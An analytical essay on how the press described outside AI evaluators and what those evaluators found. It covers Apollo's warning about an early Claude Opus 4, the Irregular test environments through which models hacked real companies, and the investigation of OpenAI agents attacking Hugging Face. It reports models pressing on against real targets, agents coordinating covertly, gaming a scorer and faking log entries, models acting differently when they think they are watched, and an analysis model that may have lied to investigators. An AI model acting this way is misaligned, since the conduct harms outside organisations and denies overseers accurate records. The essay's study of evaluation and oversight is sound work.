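TechCrunch covered this under the headline *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 AI model*. TechCrunch was right to include the words "early version". "Safety institute" was a weaker choice, because readers in 2025 could have taken it to mean a government body such as Britain's, which was called the AI Safety Institute until that February. In the article, TechCrunch called Apollo a "third-party research institute" that Anthropic had "partnered with". This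 is accurate, but "partnered" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic paid for the work. TechCrunch also reported that many of Apollo's scenarios were extreme and that Apollo thought the model's attempts at deception would probably have failed in practice.

Apollo's advice is evidence that an outsider could reach an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic's model and that the public could learn of it. But it is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, because Anthropic chose to publish the advice and by then could say that the advice no longer applied.

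### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

On August 27, 2025, the two companies announced that each had tested the other's public models for problems such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. Each designed its own tests and ran them with its own staff, and neither reported paying the other. They relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards because those would have interfered with the tests.

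OpenAI and Anthropic ran two separate tests and published two sets of results. OpenAI called the exercise a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation", which could suggest a shared test with agreed conclusions. PYMNTS's headline, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, was better because "each other's" shows that the testers were competitors, so readers can decide how much to trust them.

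The Guardian's headline was *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests*. Readers learned only from the article that the tester was Anthropic, a rival with something to gain from the story, and that the tests didn't directly reflect how the models behave in public, where extra filters apply. TechCrunch focused on policy in its headline, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, which presented testing by rivals as a safety measure. It may be one, but the person recommending it worked for one of the rivals.

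A rival is an external party, but how much to trust it depends partly on what it finds. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as its own models overall, or better. Anthropic also reported "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. That criticism may well be correct, but it is also what a competitor would like to find. The favorable finding deserves more trust because Anthropic had no commercial reason to report it.

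OpenAI's tests of the Claude 4 models had similarly mixed results. The models followed the proper order of priority well when instructions conflicted, and they tended to detect their own uncertainty. They did less well against jailbreaks, and their results on scheming varied a great deal from test to test. Both companies pointed out that their newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were better than the ones tested. The exercise therefore didn't put a planned release at risk, and each company got to reassure customers about its current product.

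The idea came up again in September 2026, when Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some people thought this unlikely because the competition was so fierce.

### The explainers of autumn 2026

By the time Musk made this suggestion, reporters were writing about the evaluators themselves. Some of the attention came from the break-in at Hugging Face and METR's investigation of it. More came from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, 2026. Amodei wanted the industry to slow its progress in AI capabilities and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that it had. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish what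 they found.

In the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko examined the proposal. The summary under the headline described "independent auditors" as a key part of plans to control frontier AI. The article itself was much more doubtful and pointed out that there was no standard for a rigorous audit. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the auditors' independence was settled and their only problem was keeping up with the technology.

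Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, was one of the critics in the article. He argued that access to documents isn't enough, because an auditor who receives a million of them can't get anything done, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he also worried that evaluators who have a desk in the office and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

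Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. Auditors who spend more time with a company's staff can learn more, but may find it harder to write a damaging report. Rotating auditors might help, but would require more of them. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and Krywko described a shortage of qualified people.

The two critics also objected to the publication terms. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, although Amodei wrote that it couldn't remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Chiodo said a company that reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since an evaluator with deep access will see things that could help an attacker. Edwards's objection is harder to answer.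 She expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical, and an outsider who sees only the edited version can't check why something was removed.

Krywko then described a problem that even a perfectly independent auditor would face. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user was an AI company employee, the models tended to be more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Chiodo wanted auditors to sample how models behave when the models don't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that this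 wouldn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

The article called Transluce "an independent nonprofit AI lab". This told readers that Transluce was a nonprofit, but they couldn't check whether it was independent because the article didn't say what it was independent of.

Curi, writing the next day, focused more on the evaluators' connections. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing groups too close to the top companies, and Curi described personal ties between METR and two of the developers it evaluates. The article gave the main facts on both sides, including METR's reply that it takes no funding from the developers and the argument that AI research has always been a small community whose members are well suited to the work.

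The headline's term "AI cops" was less accurate, because the evaluators in the article relied on voluntary arrangements rather than the legal powers that police have. Henry Papadatos, who runs the organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but depended only on their goodwill.

Curi's article also helps test the claim that the press treats commercial firms as outside auditors. It described Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, as one of many companies that "evaluate AI systems for clients", and didn't call the firm independent. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect matters such as how often models create software vulnerabilities. Readers could allow for the firm's interest in saying so because they knew it sells evaluations.

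Other outlets chose more cautious words. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters put the job title in quotation marks in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which fairly suggested that the profession was new and the title's meaning unsettled. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had described evaluators by what they do and made no claim about their independence. It reported that some had days instead of weeks to test a model before release, and that researchers often had to share a single connection with strict usage limits, which they reached before they could finish a thorough evaluation.

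In November OpenAI announced its own scheme, in which staff of four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and reported that AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of what the company had promised.

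NPR used a neutral label, "third party evaluator program". Its headline included both the company's announcement and the researchers' doubts, so someone who read only the headline would know that people in the field disagreed about the programme's value.

The press may have become more careful since 2023, but these articles are not directly comparable. The GPT-4 stories were quick reports about a surprising incident in a newly released model, whereas Krywko and NPR set out to write about evaluators. A fairer comparison would use quick reports from both years. TIME's article from March 2024 was also already as probing as most of the later ones.

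### The case for the reporters

Reporters who misidentify the testers often have little time. OpenAI published its 98-page report on the day it announced GPT-4, and Business Insider's article appeared within two days. Business Insider had asked OpenAI for comment outside normal working hours, and Vice had asked Christiano, but neither outlet got an immediate response. The account that explained how much the researcher had helped GPT-4 didn't exist yet.

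More time wouldn't always have helped reporters, because the terms of the work are often secret. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 list "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. A tester who signed this could not freely tell a reporter what the company was paying or who had to approve a publication. The reporter could still ask OpenAI. The published excerpts were illustrative and didn't identify which tester had agreed to which terms.

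Companies also supply the terms used to describe these tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said it was working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits and Accenture is a large consulting company, but the post presents all three as independent evaluators.

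Anthropic did explain that "independent" evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. This requirement is sensible and stricter than OpenAI's usage. A reporter who writes that an "independent" evaluator tested a model may therefore be using either company's meaning, and readers will probably assume something stronger than both. Putting the word in quotation marks or attributing it to the company would help a little, but it wouldn't tell readers what the arrangement was.

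Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out a tester's ties to a company. Where money and personal ties are public, a reporter can state them in less space than it takes to explain what "independent" means. When the University of Rochester shared a news item about Andrew White, one of its chemical engineers, who had also tested GPT-4 before its release, *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) described him in nine words as "a person paid by OpenAI to test the platform". Vice reported in two sentences that ARC was a nonprofit and that its head had worked for OpenAI.

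## How did the press describe Irregular, the testing firm shared by four AI companies?

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had entered the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. All four developers had used test environments from Irregular, the commercial security firm whose results also appear in the GPT-6 Astra system card. More than a dozen outlets had to explain to readers what Irregular was. The companies published their own accounts, so readers can compare what reporters wrote with what Irregular did.

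### What Irregular did

Irregular tests models for their developers before release. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on August 14, a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations and takes about 48 to 72 hours. The simulations cover the new model and at least one other for comparison. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and find hidden information.

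Irregular's account focuses on one test of whether a model could help a dishonest employee get at a company's sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real website.

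Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to notice. It doesn't say how many of these simulations it ran, so readers can't work out the number of incidents.

The developers had different arrangements with Irregular. OpenAI said Irregular was running the tests, while Anthropic described the tests as its own and Irregular as the partner that built them. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said its own prompt had told Claude there was no internet access. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said both companies could have checked the connections and reviewed the logs more carefully.

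The accounts also differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the problem to one, but Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The two companies may agree that the same kind of setup error caused all the incidents, in which case Irregular's description makes the problem sound narrower than it was.

### Who knew, and when the public found out

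Irregular got its first warning from Anthropic, one of its customers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic had found three incidents by July 24 and told Irregular about them on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29.

| Developer | Incidents in Irregular's environments | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
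|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January 2026 | Its own reviews in July and August | July 30 for three, September for the fourth |
| OpenAI | One disclosed | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | One disclosed | Irregular told it | August 5 |
| Google | A test in May in which Gemini entered three companies' systems | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 |

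Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search and found it while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and reported finding no other cases as serious.

Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment. It also had no part in the incident UK AISI reported on August 4. UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access, and they took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced its Irregular incident in the same post as its part of the UK AISI incident, which made the two easy to confuse.

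A Reuters story, which Claims Journal ran as *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), shows how readers could confuse the cases. It correctly attributed the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors. For OpenAI, it described only the Hugging Face case, although OpenAI had disclosed its Irregular incident the day before Meta's announcement. Someone who read only this story wouldn't have known that OpenAI had the same problem.

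Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, put the four disclosures together most clearly. According to the article's headline, Irregular told all four companies in late July, but Anthropic says it told Irregular. This small mistake credits Irregular with a warning that came from Anthropic, its customer.

In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on August 7 asking Irregular whether the three companies then known to be affected were the only ones. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't clarify whether this referred to setup errors or to undisclosed incidents. Irregular didn't respond when asked whether it was looking for more incidents. Neither Irregular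 nor the three developers answered questions about possible legal action or police contact.

Irregular had already told Google by then, so the correct answer to Martin's first question was no. That answer became public six weeks later.

Irregular's explanation of its timing is inconsistent. In the summary at the top of its post, Irregular says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Further down, it says the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Only the second statement was true on August 14, because Google hadn't yet commented. Irregular may have changed the summary later.

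Google, by contrast, thought the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered, which may help explain that view. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google "kept it quiet for months", which is a little unfair because Google had known for about seven weeks.

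### What reporters called the firm

Two outlets called Irregular a "testing vendor". Ofonagoro (2026) used the phrase in the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Constantin used it to argue that four independent companies losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a story about managing suppliers. "Vendor" puts the immediate error on Irregular, but it also implies that somebody chose the vendor and should have been checking its work.

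The word "contractor" would have had much the same effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) came closest to using it, describing "a third-party company named Irregular hired to help test its models". "Hired" is useful because it makes clear that Anthropic was paying. The newspaper attributed the account of what Irregular had done wrong to Anthropic and kept "misunderstanding" in quotation marks, so readers could see they were getting one side's explanation.

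Martin called Irregular a "cybersecurity evaluation firm" and referred to its "clients". The word "clients" indicates that Irregular does this work for others, which "evaluation firm" alone does not. The headline also called Irregular the "firm behind AI hacking incidents", which presented it as the main culprit. A Bloomberg story, which Claims Journal ran as *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), also blamed Irregular, describing it as "an AI safety-testing company whose misconfigurations allowed models to access the internet".

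Several outlets called Irregular a partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) called it OpenAI's "third-party safety partner". bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* described it as "a cybersecurity lab" and one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, blamed a misconfiguration by Google's "testing partner".

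The developers also used the word "partner", which suggests two organisations working toward a common goal and leaves out that one is the other's customer. Anthropic called Irregular its "evaluation partner" when describing their work together, but called such firms "vendors" when explaining that their infrastructure needed more monitoring.

"Third-party" was also a common description. CyberScoop called Irregular "another third-party cybersecurity tester" and a "private firm". Including "private firm" helped because the other tester in the sentence was UK AISI, a government institute. Without it, readers might have thought the two had similar duties to the public.

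The most generous label the press gave Irregular was "independent". The Reuters story called it "an independent company that conducts cybersecurity evaluations for Meta", which is accurate about ownership and makes clear that the work was for Meta. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, shortened this to "independent firm Irregular". The shorter version leaves readers to guess what Irregular was independent of, and makes Meta seem less connected to a mistake in a test carried out for it.

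*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) implies in its headline that no outside firm was involved. "Internal testing" is misleading about the environment, which Irregular built. But Anthropic regarded the tests as its own and wrote the prompt, so the phrase is fairer to Irregular than many of the alternatives.

Calling Irregular a partner didn't necessarily mean excusing the developer. In an August letter about the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) described Irregular as Meta's "evaluation partner" but questioned Meta's own safeguards, monitoring and procedures for authorising tests with weaker protections.

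### Did anyone present Irregular as an auditor?

None of these outlets called Irregular an "auditor". The Axios headline probably came closest to presenting it as a check on its clients, by crediting "safety testers" with finding more cases of models hacking. That description fit UK AISI, whose security monitoring detected unusual activity on July 28, but it gave too much credit to Irregular, which had left its own test environment open and told OpenAI about the problem two days after hearing from Anthropic.

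Coverage of Irregular, like coverage of Booz Allen, gives little support to the claim that the press treats commercial firms as outside auditors. "Independent firm" could give readers a similar impression, but most reporters either made the commercial relationship clear or used a vague word that the developers had supplied.

This coverage is not a typical sample, though, because reporters were writing about Irregular after something had gone wrong. They were unlikely to mistake a firm that had just made an embarrassing error for a watchdog. Coverage of a routine model launch, in which a reporter briefly repeats one of Irregular's results, would be a better test of whether they make that mistake.

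The developers came closer than the press to presenting Irregular as an independent check. Anthropic's July post said that the external partners who create and help run its cybersecurity tests "provide independent, third-party assessments of our models". OpenAI's August statement began by saying that "independent testing" helped it "validate" risks before deployment, and then described Irregular's error.

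### Rogue models or a supplier's mistake?

Reporters also differed on whether to present this as a story about dangerous models or a careless supplier. Senjo M R (2026) emphasized the models in the headline, *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*. Nolan wrote that Claude models "broke out" of their testing environment, and TechSpot wrote that they "went rogue". By contrast, the subheading of *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) was "The details point to human error on this one." Moon's article included both versions, with "escaped" in the headline and the misconfiguration in the summary.

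Accounts that describe a supplier's mistake are right about how the models reached the internet. The connection was already open, so the models didn't have to get past any barrier. "Escaped" and "broke out" are therefore wrong for these cases, though they are accurate for the Hugging Face case.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models hadn't behaved badly once they were online, given what they had been told. Irregular went further in August and wrote that its main incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour.

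In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation. It found two kinds of misbehaviour: reasoning biased toward the convenient conclusion that the internet was fake, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of the test, the model usually continued.

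Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The researchers restarted it from various points in its run and added clues that its surroundings were real. It mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate may not predict what they would do on a real network.

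Anthropic had good reason to prefer the account that blamed its supplier, which makes its later conclusion more credible. But the evidence doesn't support saying the models "went rogue" either, if that means they pursued their own goals. According to Anthropic, the models had no goal beyond the exercise they were given, in some cases tried to stop it, and didn't try to hide what they had done.

The most accurate short summary would be that Irregular's setup let the models out and some of them then behaved recklessly. Some later coverage did not reflect this. Constantin wrote on September 19 that a model acting aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise "is doing what the exercise asked". This was closer to Anthropic's view in July than to the one it had published earlier in September.

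Martin had pointed out a related inconsistency in August. Irregular's spokesperson said the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", but Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as going to "extensive lengths" to carry out its attack.

No reliable reporting seems to show that Irregular has ideological ties to its clients or to any movement. The complaints about closeness that Curi reported in Axios were about METR. Even Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, one of the more hostile articles, focused on Irregular's failure to say how many times a model had attacked a real target. It reported that critics were calling the firm's account "marketing spin". The ties the companies have documented are commercial.

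### Whom does Irregular work for?

Irregular builds test environments and also tests models itself. After testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, it published its conclusion that they "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". Irregular reached that conclusion in what it called a "collaboration" with OpenAI. The conclusion was about the models, not about whether OpenAI had tested enough, supervised its tests properly or made a sensible decision about release.

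Irregular is therefore external to the companies it works for, but as a hired tester it has no duty to assess them for anyone else. Its customers call its results independent, and the results may well be accurate. But by the definition used earlier, an independent evaluator must also be able to publish unwelcome findings without the developer's consent. Irregular knew about the incidents involving OpenAI, Meta and Google before the public did, and each time it left the announcement to the customer.

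There is a decent defence of Irregular's decision to wait. Security firms ordinarily keep their clients' incidents confidential, and no developer would give an unreleased model to a firm that might talk to reporters about it. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were notified, and they had the most urgent need to know. Its contracts aren't public, but they may have barred it from speaking first. Irregular said it waited out of respect for its customers' "respective processes". That is a reasonable way to treat customers, but an organisation working for the public would have had to consider other people too.

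Anthropic asked METR, an outside organization, to examine its conduct. Their agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Irregular had worked with Anthropic on the first review, but because it had helped cause the failure, it could hardly have judged it independently.

The developers also began to check their testers more closely. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) said that the tests had resumed under new conditions. By default, testers must seal the environment off from the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model plainly which systems are off limits and monitor it in real time. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and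 third-party evaluations above all".

These rules are sensible and would probably have prevented the incidents. They also show that the company supervises the outsider, which is the reverse of an audit. The company sets conditions for the outsider and decides whether testing can continue.

OpenAI said it would reconsider how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access. Meta said it had learned of its incident from Irregular and would publish a "full retrospective" once it had the facts.

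Irregular said it was expanding human review of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its own security assumptions. It also planned a white paper on safe testing. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that some tests still need controlled access to realistic online environments. He told Bloomberg that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do. He has a point, because a completely sealed test could lead testers to underestimate a dangerous model. But his argument supports deliberate, supervised access, and the models in these tests had been told they had no online access.

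### The risk of a shared supplier

A mistake by a shared supplier can affect several developers at once. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, and nobody noticed the problem until July. Having four large customers did not ensure that Irregular's environments were checked thoroughly. Each developer could see at most its own tests, so only Irregular could have seen the pattern across all four.

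Outsiders can also misread why the companies reported similar problems. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Maundrill that developers "conveniently finding the exact same problem" were either staging a stunt or not paying attention. Their shared testing firm is a simpler explanation, although Goller was partly right about attention. The four companies' announcements looked like separate warnings about AI, but much of what they had in common came from that firm's setup.

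Test results can mislead in the same way. If Irregular's challenges were too easy or measured the wrong skill, every developer that relied on them would make a similar error, and agreement between their system cards would be weaker evidence than it appeared. The stray runs in 2026 were too rare to change the scores much, but a subtler flaw could affect every run without causing an incident that led anyone to investigate.

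Anthropic's new rules address one such flaw by requiring testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved, because models that can't reach their target often look for another way to finish. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to real systems.

A shared supplier has advantages too. Running the same challenges on several companies' models makes the results easier to compare, and the supplier can fix a fault for everyone at once. It can also pass on warnings quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on a Monday, and OpenAI heard from Irregular two days later. If each developer had used a different firm, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

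This only works if the supplier passes the warning on. Irregular has called for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate and share information, which would help its customers. The arrangement would help the public as well only if it set a disclosure deadline that didn't depend on when the last customer was ready.

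## How independent was the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident?

The outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that work on AI safety. They published the terms of their work in unusual detail, so readers can check how independent the investigation was.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

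OpenAI published its own account on August 26, in a 37-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The outside investigation's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist and took part as a METR contractor.

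### What OpenAI asked them to investigate

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited the dates. METR had just proposed that AI companies log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on July 29, and the investigators started work at OpenAI at 6:30 that evening.

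The investigators had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The benchmark had, because many of its tasks were unintentionally impossible and the agents looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, but its answer put some of the blame on the benchmark.

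The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

The agreed period for the investigation ran from June 26 to July 13. Fortune gave it as July 7 to 13, as did Greenblatt (2026) in a short summary of the report. Nearly all the evidence came from those days. The agents' use of hidden message boards in training since May was out of scope, as was their further break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

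These limits kept the investigators from examining OpenAI's conduct. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but nobody asked the outside investigators to find out why neither warning had led to a stronger response.

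### What the investigators could see

The original plan was for two days of work. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 more when the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, submitted on August 1, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

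On August 3, the outside investigators proposed a broader set of records. OpenAI said this would take substantially more time, and the investigators agreed to proceed without it as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to study the material they had. They took a random sample of messages and tried to identify the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

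OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators returned on August 15 and 16. This time they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their set. They also found that some agents had faked parts of their own records, which their earlier searches had missed.

A report based on the first two days would have been much weaker. The investigators deserve credit for measuring how much they were missing, and OpenAI for responding. But the investigators got the better evidence because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

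The investigators had to take some things on trust. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, and OpenAI assured them they were missing no critical steps from the preceding ten days. In its own report, OpenAI described agents sharing commands and credentials on a message board during those ten days.

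Wijk and colleagues also had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they found no sign of redaction. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

### Who could change the text

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It sent four rounds of comments between August 2 and August 24, and some comments addressed more than confidentiality. The investigators made corrections in response and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

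The private version of the report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, though its own report described the model as trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Readers can't tell whether the removed context included more sensitive details.

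The investigators had one useful protection, a statement at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut, they would have had to change that statement. Readers would then probably have learned that something was missing, though not what it was. METR had no such arrangement when it tested GPT-4.

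The report discloses that METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models. METR also had a less tangible conflict, disclosed in a footnote, because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and the investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

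The investigators say that concern about developers' reactions affected how they handled the text. Few evaluators would volunteer this, and because it comes from the investigators themselves, it is better evidence against full independence than anything METR's critics have produced.

### Where the two accounts differ

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions, and its August technical report gave much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. But the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

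In its blog post, OpenAI came closer to the outsiders' view, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking long after they had the solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. These were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI may have meant that no agent had rewritten a log afterwards, and the investigators found no successful case of that either. Still, someone reading only OpenAI's sentence would think the records were intact, when the investigators had found false entries in them.

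OpenAI also emphasized the agents' ethical objections more than Wijk and colleagues did. Its post quoted agents that refused to take part and described how one agent vetoed a plan to email a real person. Wijk and colleagues discussed what appears to be the same exchange but noted that the agent behind the veto had probably joined the attack. They found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, and that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

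The outside investigators' findings on tampering and scruples are less favorable to OpenAI's models than OpenAI's own findings. This is good evidence that the investigators used their own judgment, and OpenAI let them publish the results.

### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using what they estimate was about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

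GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues warned at length about relying on it. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

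The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They noticed no specific case, but were not confident they would have noticed one. They also thought the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, which seems right.

METR spent the credits on this investigation, so they were less like a fee than like staff lent to an auditor. But METR used them to run an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. Another developer's model would have had its own faults, but it would not have been involved. Using one may have been impractical, because the investigators apparently could study the records only on OpenAI's premises.

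### The dispute over METR's ties

Curi reported in September that critics also objected to METR's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger. One of the lead outside investigators, whom Curi didn't name, is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

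The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would also join its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and would attend the business's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI had said in July that the same committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face incident.

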